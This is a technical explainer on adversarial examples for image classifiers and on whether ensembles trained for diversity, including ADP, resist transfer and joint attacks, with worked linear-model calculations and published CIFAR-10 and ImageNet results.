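# Ensembles trained for diversity as a defence against transferable adversarial examples

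## Adversarial examples, transfer and ensembles

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In image recognition, the change is usually a faint pattern laid over a photograph. A person still sees a cat, but the network outputs "dog". These patterns also transfer, meaning that a pattern computed against one network often causes errors in another that the attacker has never had access to.

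An ensemble is a group of classifiers, called members, that together produce one prediction. Since 2019, several research groups have trained ensembles whose members fail on different patterns, hoping that no single pattern fools the whole ensemble. Whether this defence works depends heavily on how strong the attack is and what it targets.

### The perturbation budget

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define an adversarial example for an image x with true label y as an image x′ that is close to x and that the classifier gets wrong. Closeness is usually measured by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). Under this measure, every pixel may change by up to ε, the perturbation budget.

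Image files store pixel values from 0 to 255, while most papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying by 255 converts back:

| Budget (0 to 1 scale) | On the 255 scale |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 2.5 |
| 0.02 | about 5 |
| 0.031 | about 8 |

The last row is the customary budget for CIFAR-10, the dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes that researchers use for most of these experiments. It appears in papers as 0.03, 0.031, 8/255 or 8, and the differences are too small to matter. A defence that keeps half its accuracy at 0.01, however, has faced an attacker with less than a third of the usual budget. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and a much easier task, the customary budget is 0.3.

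### How an attacker finds the perturbation

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. An attacker with access to the weights leaves them alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction for each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many smaller ones:

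$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here L is the loss and α the step size. The sign function moves each pixel up or down by α, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to within that limit.

The attacker sets the step size α, the number of steps and the number of random restarts. If α is too large, the search bounces around the edges of the permitted region, and if it is too small, the search runs out of steps before making much progress. Taking more steps lets the search follow a curved loss surface that a single step would miss. Random restarts repeat the search from different points in the permitted region, and the attack counts as a success if any run succeeds.

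These settings change the results by several points. Mądry and colleagues measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack, for one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. The network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. For an MNIST network, also at a fixed budget, robust accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starting points. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, since a better search may find adversarial examples that this one missed.

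PGD can also fail in ways that more steps won't fix. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates of robustness to the fixed step size and to cross-entropy, the usual loss. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability of the true class, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Multiplying a network's logits (raw class scores, before conversion to probabilities) by a large constant changes no predictions, but it can push p so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to step in. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this problem, and dividing its logits by a constant made the attack far more effective.

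AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks for evaluating robustness. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one of them with a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's outputs and no gradients. On more than 50 published classifiers, AutoAttack nearly always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 of the classifiers, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

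AutoAttack has held up well on conventional defences. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) chained 17 attacks and lowered the accuracy of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 models by less than one point more than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack was still a popular benchmark in 2026, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that passing it proves a defence is robust.

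### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the defended system, including its weights. An attacker who lacks the weights can use a transfer attack, which is developed on a substitute model, or surrogate. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) describes a typical version in which the attacker knows the target's architecture and training data, trains a surrogate on the same data, runs a white-box attack on it and submits the resulting images to the target.

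Transfer attacks are weaker than attacks computed on the target network itself, and how much weaker depends on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 50.0% accuracy against 7-step PGD computed on the network itself. It kept 64.2% when they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy. When the surrogate was a copy with ordinary training, the network kept 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on unmodified images.

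An attacker who holds all of an ensemble's weights can compute the perturbation against one member or against the combined output. An attack on one member amounts to a transfer attack on the others, so a high score against it is little evidence that the ensemble would withstand an attack on the combined output.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences published at leading conferences, including three ensembles built for diversity. Nearly all the original papers had included some adaptive evaluation. The team bypassed all thirteen defences, mostly with simpler attacks than those papers had used, and concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which applies to AutoAttack too.

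### Gradient masking

Some defences rely on gradient masking, which spoils the gradients used to find adversarial examples but leaves the examples in place. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The causes of the masking included operations with no derivative, randomness inside the network, and computations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded during backpropagation.

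They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack. The many-step search should do at least as well, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck.
- Accuracy stays above zero at a huge budget. An attacker who may change every pixel completely can replace the cat with a dog, and no classifier should survive that.
- A transfer attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
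- Random guessing inside the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient search finds none.
- Raising the budget does not raise the attack's success.

For comparison, *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a healthy pattern of results. Accuracy was 76.31% after one step of PGD and 43.65% after twenty, but 59.17% when the twenty-step attack was transferred from a surrogate. White-box accuracy fell from 43.65% at a budget of 8/255 to 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and zero at 64/255.

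Passing all five checks is weaker evidence of robustness than authors have often assumed. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) presents a defence that injects noise and passes every check, yet loses most of its apparent robustness when the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise.

### Adversarial training and its price

One defence in the nine-paper review held up to its authors' claims without masking its gradients: adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it. They wrote it as a problem with two opposed parts,

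$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

where θ stands for the weights and δ for the perturbation. In practice each training step runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, then updates the weights to classify the resulting images correctly.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, known as clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network in these experiments reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training, but the adversarially trained version kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training also needs larger networks. Mądry and colleagues found that small ones could collapse into predicting a single class for every image.

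### Why adversarial examples transfer

The idea behind diversity training came from two accounts of why adversarial examples transfer. The first concerns the features that networks learn. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation. They argue that many features are useful but fragile, meaning not robust. A network trained only for accuracy learns these as well as robust features, and two networks trained on the same data tend to learn similar ones. A perturbation that flips a shared fragile feature then fools both networks.

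The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a network on images that all look mislabelled to a person. Each CIFAR-10 training image was perturbed until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled with that class. A new network trained on these images was tested on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It scored 63.3% when the target classes were chosen at random, compared with 10% for guessing. It still scored 43.7% when each class was mapped to one fixed wrong class, so that the visible content pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The useful signal must have come largely from the perturbations.

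Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on such a dataset, built with a ResNet-50 (a common image network). The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures is a small sample, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of adversarial example exist, including some that an independent researcher built not to transfer. A later refinement, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), argues that fragile features rest on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. If so, giving each ensemble member a separate set of fragile features may be harder than the original account suggests.

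The second account is geometric. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many mutually perpendicular directions lead from an image to a misclassification. Suppose a perturbation works if the cosine of its angle to the gradient is at least α (no longer the step size). They proved that about 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can meet that condition, capped at the number of pixels, so a minimum cosine of 0.2 allows about 25.

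On MNIST, with two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 such directions per image for the first network, about 25 of which also fooled the second. For a pair of convolutional networks, the type commonly used for images, they found only 15 directions, of which about 2 transferred. The 25-dimensional shared space that later papers often cite is the larger of these two results, and both come from a simple dataset with a large perturbation budget.

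The same study measured how far apart the networks' decision boundaries lie. In an adversarial direction, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the image, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first, so an attacker who goes slightly past the first boundary also crosses the second.

Tramèr and colleagues then constructed a case where transfer fails. On a modified version of MNIST, adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier, though each was vulnerable to direct attack. They inferred that defences against transfer attacks may be possible even for models that a direct attack can break. Diversity training applies this idea within an ensemble.

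### Three ways to combine members

An ensemble needs a rule for turning several outputs into one. It can average the members' probabilities, average their logits (summing them picks the same class), or take a majority vote. Suppose that three members look at a perturbed picture of a cat, with only two classes to choose from:

| Member | Cat logit | Dog logit | Cat probability | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
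| A | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | cat |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | cat |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0.0001 | dog |
| Combined | 1.33 | 3 | 0.59 | cat, 2 to 1 |

Averaging logits gives "dog", while averaging probabilities and voting both give "cat". Logits are unbounded, so one very confident member can outweigh the rest. Averaging probabilities limits that member's influence, because a probability can't exceed 1, but doesn't remove it. If A and B favoured "cat" by only half a logit, each would give it a probability of 0.62, the average would fall to 0.41, and only the vote would still give the correct answer, "cat".

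In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) combined three adversarially trained classifiers and attacked the combined output with perturbations of up to 8/255. When the ensemble summed its members' logits, its accuracy under attack was 51.9%, lower than its best member's 54.86%, because one member's confident errors skewed the sum. When the members voted instead, accuracy was about 57%.

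Some of that gap may exist because a vote is hard to attack. A vote count changes in jumps and has no gradient, so the attacker must use a smoother substitute, often the summed logits. Devvrit and colleagues designed several new attacks for this problem and reported the lowest accuracy under any of them.

### The hope behind diversity training

Adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile features, which lowers clean accuracy because those features help classify clean inputs. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) most clearly describes the alternative, in which every member keeps its fragile features and most of its clean accuracy, but different members rely on different features. Each member remains easy to fool individually, but a perturbation that fools one should not fool the others, so the combined prediction should remain correct. Kariyappa and Qureshi illustrated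 the same idea with overlapping circles, one for each member's adversarial directions. Training pushes the circles apart until little overlap remains for an attacker to use.

Both papers focused first on transfer attacks, on the grounds that deployed systems seldom expose their weights. Yang and colleagues wrote that their method would still need adversarial training to protect against white-box attackers.

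## What low transfer between members does for the combined output

Even if diversity training works perfectly, so that a perturbation computed against one member never fools another, an attacker who holds all the weights can still compute a perturbation against the combined output. For a linear model with two classes, we can calculate exactly how much larger that perturbation must be than one that fools a single member. Real networks are nonlinear, so this case is only an illustration, but it shows why low transfer does not guarantee a robust ensemble.

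### A linear model of the averaged output

Each of M members gives a picture x the score f_i(x) = w_i · x + b_i, which is its cat logit minus its dog logit, so a positive score means "cat". On one picture of a cat, every member's score is m, the margin. The gradient of each score is w_i. All the gradients have length g, and the angle between any two has cosine c. With two classes, the loss gradient points opposite to w_i, so c is also the cosine between any two members' loss gradients, known as their gradient alignment.

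A perturbation δ changes member i's score by w_i · δ. For now, we measure the size of δ by its length (the L2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The smallest perturbation that fools one member points directly against that member's gradient. It lowers the score by g per unit of length, so a length of m/g brings the score to zero. The same perturbation changes the other members' scores from m to m(1 − c), which leaves them at m if c is zero.

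The averaged score also starts at m, but its gradient is the average of the w_i, which is shorter than g because the members partly disagree. To find its squared length, add up all M² dot products between members' gradients and divide by M². Of these products, M equal g² and the other M(M − 1) equal cg²:

$$\|\bar w\|^2 = \frac{M g^2 + M(M-1)\,c\,g^2}{M^2} = g^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}$$

Dividing the margin by this length gives the smallest perturbation that brings the averaged output to its boundary:

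$$\frac{m}{\|\bar w\|} = \frac{m}{g}\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)c}}$$

For three members, the square root is 1.22 at c = 0.5 and 1.73 at c = 0. So even when an attack on one member leaves the others untouched, a joint attack needs only 1.73 times the size. Adding members increases this factor slowly. With perpendicular gradients (c = 0) it is √M, so a tenfold gain takes 100 members. With any positive c, it stays below 1/√c (1.41 at c = 0.5) however many members there are.

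In an example with c = 0, a picture has three pixels, each with the value 1, and each member's score is the value of its own pixel. Subtracting 1 from the first pixel brings the first member to its boundary and does not affect the others. Subtracting 1 from all three pixels brings every member to its boundary, and the length of that change is √3, or about 1.73.

Majority voting is weaker here because the attacker needs to fool only two of the three members. Subtracting 1 from each of two pixels gives a perturbation of length √2, or about 1.41. For general c, the factor for two members is √(2/(1 + c)).

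The table gives the perturbation sizes needed for three members, in multiples of m/g. In the last two columns, the attacker follows a single member's gradient and keeps moving in that direction.

| Cosine c | Joint attack, average | Joint attack, vote | One member's gradient, average | One member's gradient, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 3 | never succeeds |

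A perturbation 41% larger than the one that fools a single member changes the perpendicular ensemble's vote. Testing the ensemble by attacking one member at a time would miss this and wrongly suggest that the vote can't be broken.

Perpendicular gradients lower transfer in practice, at least on easy data. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes 16 pairs of small networks trained on MNIST, eight with perpendicular gradients and eight with parallel gradients. The median transfer rate was about 17% for the perpendicular pairs and 92% for the parallel pairs. The attacks targeted one member of each pair, so they correspond to the table's last two columns.

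### A budget for each pixel

The usual per-pixel budget puts no limit on the total length, which changes the calculation. An attacker with budget ε moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the score, so the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. One member reaches its boundary when

$$\epsilon = \frac{m}{\sum_j |w_{ij}|}$$

where j runs over the pixels. The averaged output follows the same rule with the averaged gradient.

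In the three-pixel picture, the joint attack changes each pixel by 1, and so does the attack on one member. Both therefore need the same per-pixel budget. Whenever the members' gradients occupy separate pixels, transfer and the cosine are both zero, but the ensemble is exactly as fragile as one member. Averaging divides each member's gradient entries by M, but there are M times as many non-zero entries, so the sum of absolute values stays the same. The attacker can use the full budget on every member's pixels at once.

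If every gradient instead covers the whole picture, with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine is again close to zero, but the members' gradients now conflict at the same pixels. Averaging typically shrinks the entries by a factor of √M, so the attacker needs about √M times the budget.

The two ensembles have the same gradient alignment and almost the same transfer rate, but one gains nothing and the other gains √M. A penalty on the cosine alone, such as the one Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed, is the same for both, although their choice of activation function discourages gradients full of zeros. Theory is of little help here because Tramèr and colleagues counted perpendicular adversarial directions using ordinary length and left the per-pixel version as an open problem.

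Even in the favourable case, where members have dense random gradients, the ensemble gains little robustness relative to the customary budget of 8/255. If a change of 1/255 fools a single member, fooling the combined output of three would take about 1.7/255, and it would take 64 members to raise that to 8/255.

### When the gradients cancel

The formula allows c to be negative. At c = −1/(M − 1), which is −0.5 for three members, the gradients add up to zero and the smallest perturbation that changes the label becomes infinite. In a linear model, though, a zero gradient means that the averaged score is the same for every picture, so the ensemble would give every picture the same label.

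Accurate members can't cancel that far. Suppose every member correctly classifies a picture of a dog with a score of −m or lower, and let D be its distance from the cat picture. Every member's score falls by at least 2m between the two pictures, so the average does too. Its gradient must therefore have a length of at least 2m/D, and the boundary lies at most halfway to the dog. Members that all tell cats from dogs must share some direction from one to the other, which an attacker can use. A boundary halfway to the dog would still be a huge improvement on real networks, so this limit rules out full cancellation but barely restricts partial cancellation.

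Curved models can cancel completely at the picture itself, because their gradients change from place to place. Suppose that along some line through the picture, at distance t, two members have the scores

$$f_1(t) = 1 + t - \tfrac{1}{2}t^2, \qquad f_2(t) = 1 - t - \tfrac{1}{2}t^2$$

At t = 0 the two members' slopes are +1 and −1, so the averaged slope is zero and the linear formula would put the boundary infinitely far away. The averaged score is 1 − t²/2, which reaches zero at t = 1.41. The second member alone reaches its boundary at t = 0.73, so the ensemble's boundary is about 1.9 times as far away. But an attack that starts exactly at the picture has no slope to follow, and its failure may make the ensemble look unbreakable.

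This is gradient masking caused by the members' disagreement. In this example a random start would get around it, since any small step away from the picture reveals the slope, but a rougher loss surface could defeat random starts too. *TRS* (2021) shows more generally that perpendicular gradients guarantee low transfer only if the models are also smooth, meaning their gradients change slowly.

### Where the linear model breaks down

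The calculation assumed equally strong members. Suppose instead that three members have perpendicular gradients and a margin of 1 each, but one has a gradient of length 5 and the other two have gradients of length 1. The averaged gradient has length √27/3, or 1.73, so a perturbation of length 0.58 fools the averaged output. Either of the stronger members on its own would have withstood anything shorter than 1. Voting does better, because the attacker must fool the weak member and one strong one, which takes a perturbation of length 1.02. Devvrit and colleagues' ensemble followed the same pattern.

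*Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) applies similar reasoning to provable robustness. Averaging helps when parts of the members' linear terms cancel, but equal weights over a few models don't guarantee this, so the paper's method optimises the weights.

Linearity is the more serious assumption. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which rates ensembles by the diversity of their gradients, explicitly assumes that a perturbation lowers a member's confidence in the true class exactly when it points against the gradient of that confidence. This is assumed to hold for most inputs and reasonably small perturbations.

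In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared five networks trained separately on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04, although nobody had trained them to differ.

Very small perturbations behaved as the linear model predicts. Attacks that changed pixel values by a root mean square of 1.2 to 1.6 on the 0 to 255 scale fooled their target network on every picture, while the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the pictures correctly. When the root mean square change was about 23, the other networks' accuracy fell to between 5% and 39%. Their accuracy was 67% to 86% under random noise of about that size, so noise alone doesn't account for the drop.

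Nearly perpendicular gradients therefore did not prevent transfer once the perturbation was large. Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that the gradient changes direction as the picture changes, and that the networks' decision boundaries lie in similar places even where their gradients at the original picture point in different directions. The boundary plots behind this explanation cover a single photograph.

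Liu and colleagues also attacked four networks together by averaging their probabilities. With a typical change of about 17, smaller than in the large single-network attacks, all four misclassified every picture. The fifth network, which the attack had not used, classified at most 6% of them correctly. The researchers did not search for the smallest joint perturbation, so their figures don't test the √M factor.

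### Transfer matrices and joint attacks

Papers on ensembles often report a transfer matrix, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the share of adversarial examples made on member i that fool member j. For each picture, the matrix covers one perturbation per member. But the combined output is vulnerable if any perturbation within the budget fools it, including one that no attack on a single member would produce. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) observes that earlier work on diverse ensembles relied on existing attack methods and offered no proof covering every perturbation.

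Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested both on the same models. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to which, whereas convolutional networks pass small filters over it. For each pair of models, the team made adversarial examples on one with three standard attacks, tested them on the other and kept the highest transfer rate. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.031:

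| Attacked model | Tested model | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | Smaller transformer | 78.4% |
| ResNet-56 | ResNet-164 | 87.2% |
| Large transformer | ResNet-164 | 14.8% |
| ResNet-164 | Large transformer | 5.0% |
| Large transformer | Big Transfer network | 44.7% |
| Big Transfer network | Large transformer | 13.7% |

The ResNets and the Big Transfer network are all convolutional, but the Big Transfer network, like the transformers, was first trained on a much larger set of photographs. Without diversity training, transfer is high within a family and mostly low between families. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also found low transfer between families. It found the same asymmetry with attacks that use no gradients, where examples made on convolutional networks fooled transformers much less often than examples made on transformers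 fooled convolutional networks.

Mahmood and colleagues then paired the large transformer with a convolutional network, Big Transfer. One of the two, chosen at random, classified each picture, so an attack's success rate against the pair is the average of its success rates against both members. On ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 0.062, an attack on the transformer fooled the transformer every time and the convolutional network 26.3% of the time. The average is 63.15%, which suggests a robust accuracy of 36.85% for the pair. They calculated this estimate only to reject it, because it covers attacks on just one member.

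Their joint attack, the self-attention gradient attack, computes a weighted sum of the two members' loss gradients at every step and moves each pixel according to the sign of that sum. It also multiplies the transformer's gradient by a map of the pixels the transformer attends to most. On ImageNet, the attack left the transformer with 13.3% accuracy and the convolutional network with 12.0%, so at least 74.7% of the perturbed images must have fooled both, compared with 26.3% for the attack on the transformer alone. These figures come from the supplement and imply an average success rate of 87.3%, while the main text gives 91.8%, but both are far above 63.15%.

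The CIFAR-10 result is less striking. The joint attack left the two members with accuracies of 27.3% and 24.7%, so at least 48% of the images fooled both. The attack on the transformer alone had already transferred to the other member 44.7% of the time.

The joint attack's success depended heavily on how it weighted the members. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, it cut the convolutional network's accuracy to 0.1% but left the transformer at 94.9%, probably because the convolutional network's gradient was much larger and set the sign of the equally weighted sum at nearly every pixel. The balanced result required a weight of 0.9998 on the transformer and 0.0002 on the convolutional network. This imbalance does not appear in the linear model, which gives every member the same g. A joint attack can therefore fail because its weights are poorly chosen, which makes the ensemble look robust.

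Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, found a starker case when they paired a transformer with a spiking network, whose neurons output only 0 or 1, so an attacker has to estimate its gradient. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, the best attack on a single member fooled both members 12.5% of the time, and an equally weighted joint attack did so 23.9% of the time. A joint attack that adjusted the weights at every step, separately for each picture and pixel, reached 96.8%. It also switched between several estimates of the spiking network's gradient, so the weights may not explain the whole increase.

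Requiring an attack to fool every member is a strict standard. Xu and colleagues note that other papers count an attack as successful if any member is wrong. By that standard, the attack on the ImageNet transformer would have a 100% success rate against the pair. The rate would be 26.3% if both members had to be wrong, and 63.15% if one member were selected at random.

Joint attacks were less effective against adversarially trained members. Xu and colleagues combined two spiking networks with different defences. Direct attacks fooled one network 56.0% of the time and the other 100%. Attacks on either member alone fooled both in at most 8.6% of cases, and the joint attack fooled both in 25.4%. Fooling the whole pair was therefore harder than fooling its stronger member, at least for this attack. An averaged output might do worse, because the weaker member's errors could outweigh the stronger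 one's correct answers.

Low transfer did help against attackers without access to the weights. Mahmood and colleagues trained a surrogate transformer on the full CIFAR-10 training set, using labels obtained by querying the pair, and attacked the surrogate. The pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model. Against RayS, which repeatedly queries the target and uses only the predicted class, the gain was 66.5 points. Some of this gain may come from the random selection, since RayS searches for a decision boundary and would have received predictions from two different models. The surrogate attack also used only one transformer. An attacker could train a surrogate from each family and attack them together, and Liu and colleagues' results on a fifth network suggest that such perturbations would transfer better.

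## Diverse wrong-class predictions (ADP, 2019)

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) trains the members of an ensemble to differ in which wrong class they rank highest. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* to reduce the transfer of adversarial examples between members while keeping the ensemble accurate on ordinary images.

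A classifier gives some probability to classes it doesn't choose. For a picture of a dog, its second choice might be "cat". If every member of the ensemble has the same second choice, a perturbation that makes one member classify the dog as a cat may well do the same to the rest. The hope behind ADP is that the perturbation will have less effect on a member that gives "cat" almost no probability.

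Earlier work on ensemble diversity encouraged members to make mistakes on different inputs. That suits weak classifiers, which already make many mistakes. Deep networks classify nearly all their training images correctly, so making their errors differ would mean adding errors. Pang and colleagues avoided this by leaving the true class out of their measure of diversity.

### Diversity as a volume

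Suppose there are K members and L classes. For an image with true class y, member k outputs a vector of L probabilities, F^k. The calculation removes the entry for the true class and rescales the other L − 1 entries to give a vector of Euclidean length 1. This vector records how the member divides probability among the wrong classes, but not their total probability.

These vectors form the columns of a matrix M̃, and the ensemble diversity is

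$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(\tilde M^{\top} \tilde M)$$

which equals the squared volume of the box that the vectors span. With two members, it is 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. With three members whose pairwise cosines all equal c, it is 1 − 3c² + 2c³. Diversity is then 0.028 at a cosine of 0.9, 0.5 at a cosine of 0.5, and 1, the maximum, when the vectors are perpendicular. Here the cosine compares the members' predictions, whereas gradient alignment compares their loss gradients.

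Probabilities can't be negative, so two of these vectors are perpendicular only if no wrong class gets probability from both members. At maximum diversity, each wrong class therefore gets probability from at most one member.

### The loss and its optimum

All the members train together on the same batches of images. For each image, training minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} -\log F^k_y \;-\; \alpha\, H(\mathcal F) \;-\; \beta \log \mathrm{ED}$$

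The first term is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the members. In the second term, 𝓕 is the average of the members' probabilities and H is its entropy, −Σ 𝓕_j log 𝓕_j, which is highest when the average gives every class the same probability. The third term is the logarithm of the diversity. The weights α and β scale the last two terms, and in the full version of ADP they are 2 and 0.5.

Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term has no effect on the optimum without the entropy term (their Theorem 1). If α is zero, the best solution gives the true class a probability of 1 in every member, as ordinary training would. Because of the rescaling, diversity depends only on the direction of each member's wrong-class vector. If a member gives three wrong classes a probability of 0.1 each, cutting each to 0.001 and moving the rest to the true class lowers the cross-entropy without changing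 that direction. Training can therefore keep shrinking the wrong-class probabilities towards zero without reducing diversity.

The entropy term stops this by keeping some probability on the wrong classes. With α above zero and β at zero, the optimum gives the true class the same probability p in every member, and the averaged output divides the remaining 1 − p equally among the wrong classes (Theorem 2). The value of p satisfies

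$$\frac{1}{p} = \frac{\alpha}{K} \log \frac{p\,(L-1)}{1-p}$$

This resembles label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network towards, say, 90% confidence in the true class instead of 100%. But the entropy term constrains only the members' average prediction. Each member can still divide its wrong-class probability differently from the others, and the diversity term rewards members for doing so.

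When K divides L − 1 exactly, both terms can reach their best values at once. Three members and ten classes meet this condition, since 3 divides 9. At the optimum, the nine wrong classes split into three groups of three, and each member spreads its remaining probability equally over one group. Solving the equation with α = 2 gives p ≈ 0.59. For a picture of a dog, one such solution is:

| Class | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
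|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (true class) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Car, frog, ship (each) | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Plane, truck, cat (each) | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Bird, deer, horse (each) | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.046 |

The grouping may differ from image to image, even for two pictures of dogs, which is why the method's name includes "adaptive".

These results assume that each network can produce any output for any image. They also describe only unperturbed training images, so they don't prove that a perturbation will fail to transfer. The gradient that an attacker uses shows where the argument is incomplete. If z_j is a member's logit for class j, the gradient of its cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

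$$\nabla_x L_k = \sum_{j \neq y} F^k_j \,(\nabla_x z^k_j - \nabla_x z^k_y)$$

An attack on one member therefore starts by raising the logits of the wrong classes to which that member already assigns relatively high probability. ADP makes those classes differ between members. But the attack also lowers the true-class logit, and the ADP loss does not make the members' true-class gradients differ. The wrong-class probabilities also change as the attack proceeds, and training includes no check that they stay diverse away from the original image.

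### What the original evaluation found

Pang and colleagues compared an ADP ensemble of three ResNet-20s, which are small 20-layer networks, with an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On CIFAR-10, ADP lowered the members' average clean accuracy from about 91.5% to 90.5% but raised the ensemble's accuracy from 93.2% to 93.4%. Training took only about 10% longer.

The white-box attacks targeted the combined output, the average of the members' probabilities. Besides FGSM and PGD, they included the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD started from the original image instead of a random point nearby, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation without a fixed budget. The constant c in that attack sets how much weight it gives to causing an error rather than keeping the change small. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

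| Attack | Ordinary ensemble | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 36.5% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| BIM, ε = 0.01 | 18.5% | 44.0% | 46.6% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 23.4% | 43.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 6.6% | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, c = 0.1 | 18.8% | 19.2% | 25.6% |

Under PGD at a budget of 0.01, ADP raised accuracy by 25 percentage points. The entropy term achieved 19.8 of those points without the explicit diversity term. But in the strongest Carlini–Wagner setting, the gain was small, and almost all of it appeared only when the diversity term was added.

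Pang and colleagues noted that the entropy term alone produced far more diverse predictions than ordinary training, so diversity may still explain some of the term's benefit. But the term also made the predictions less confident. The paper doesn't compare it with an ensemble of separately trained, label-smoothed networks, a comparison that could have distinguished the two effects.

ADP's lead also shrank in a larger ensemble. With five members instead of three, the ordinary ensemble's accuracy under PGD at 0.01 rose from 23.4% to 37.4%, while ADP's fell from 48.4% to 44.2%. Five doesn't divide nine, so the exact optimum no longer applies, and Pang and colleagues took ADP's remaining lead as evidence that this hardly matters. But the lead dropped from 25 points to 6.8, mostly because the ordinary ensemble improved.

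On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ADP raised accuracy under PGD at 0.01 only from 11.7% to 18.3%. The researchers attributed the small gain to the 99 wrong classes each getting so little probability that the diversity term becomes hard to optimise numerically. They suggested softening the predictions during training but left this for future work.

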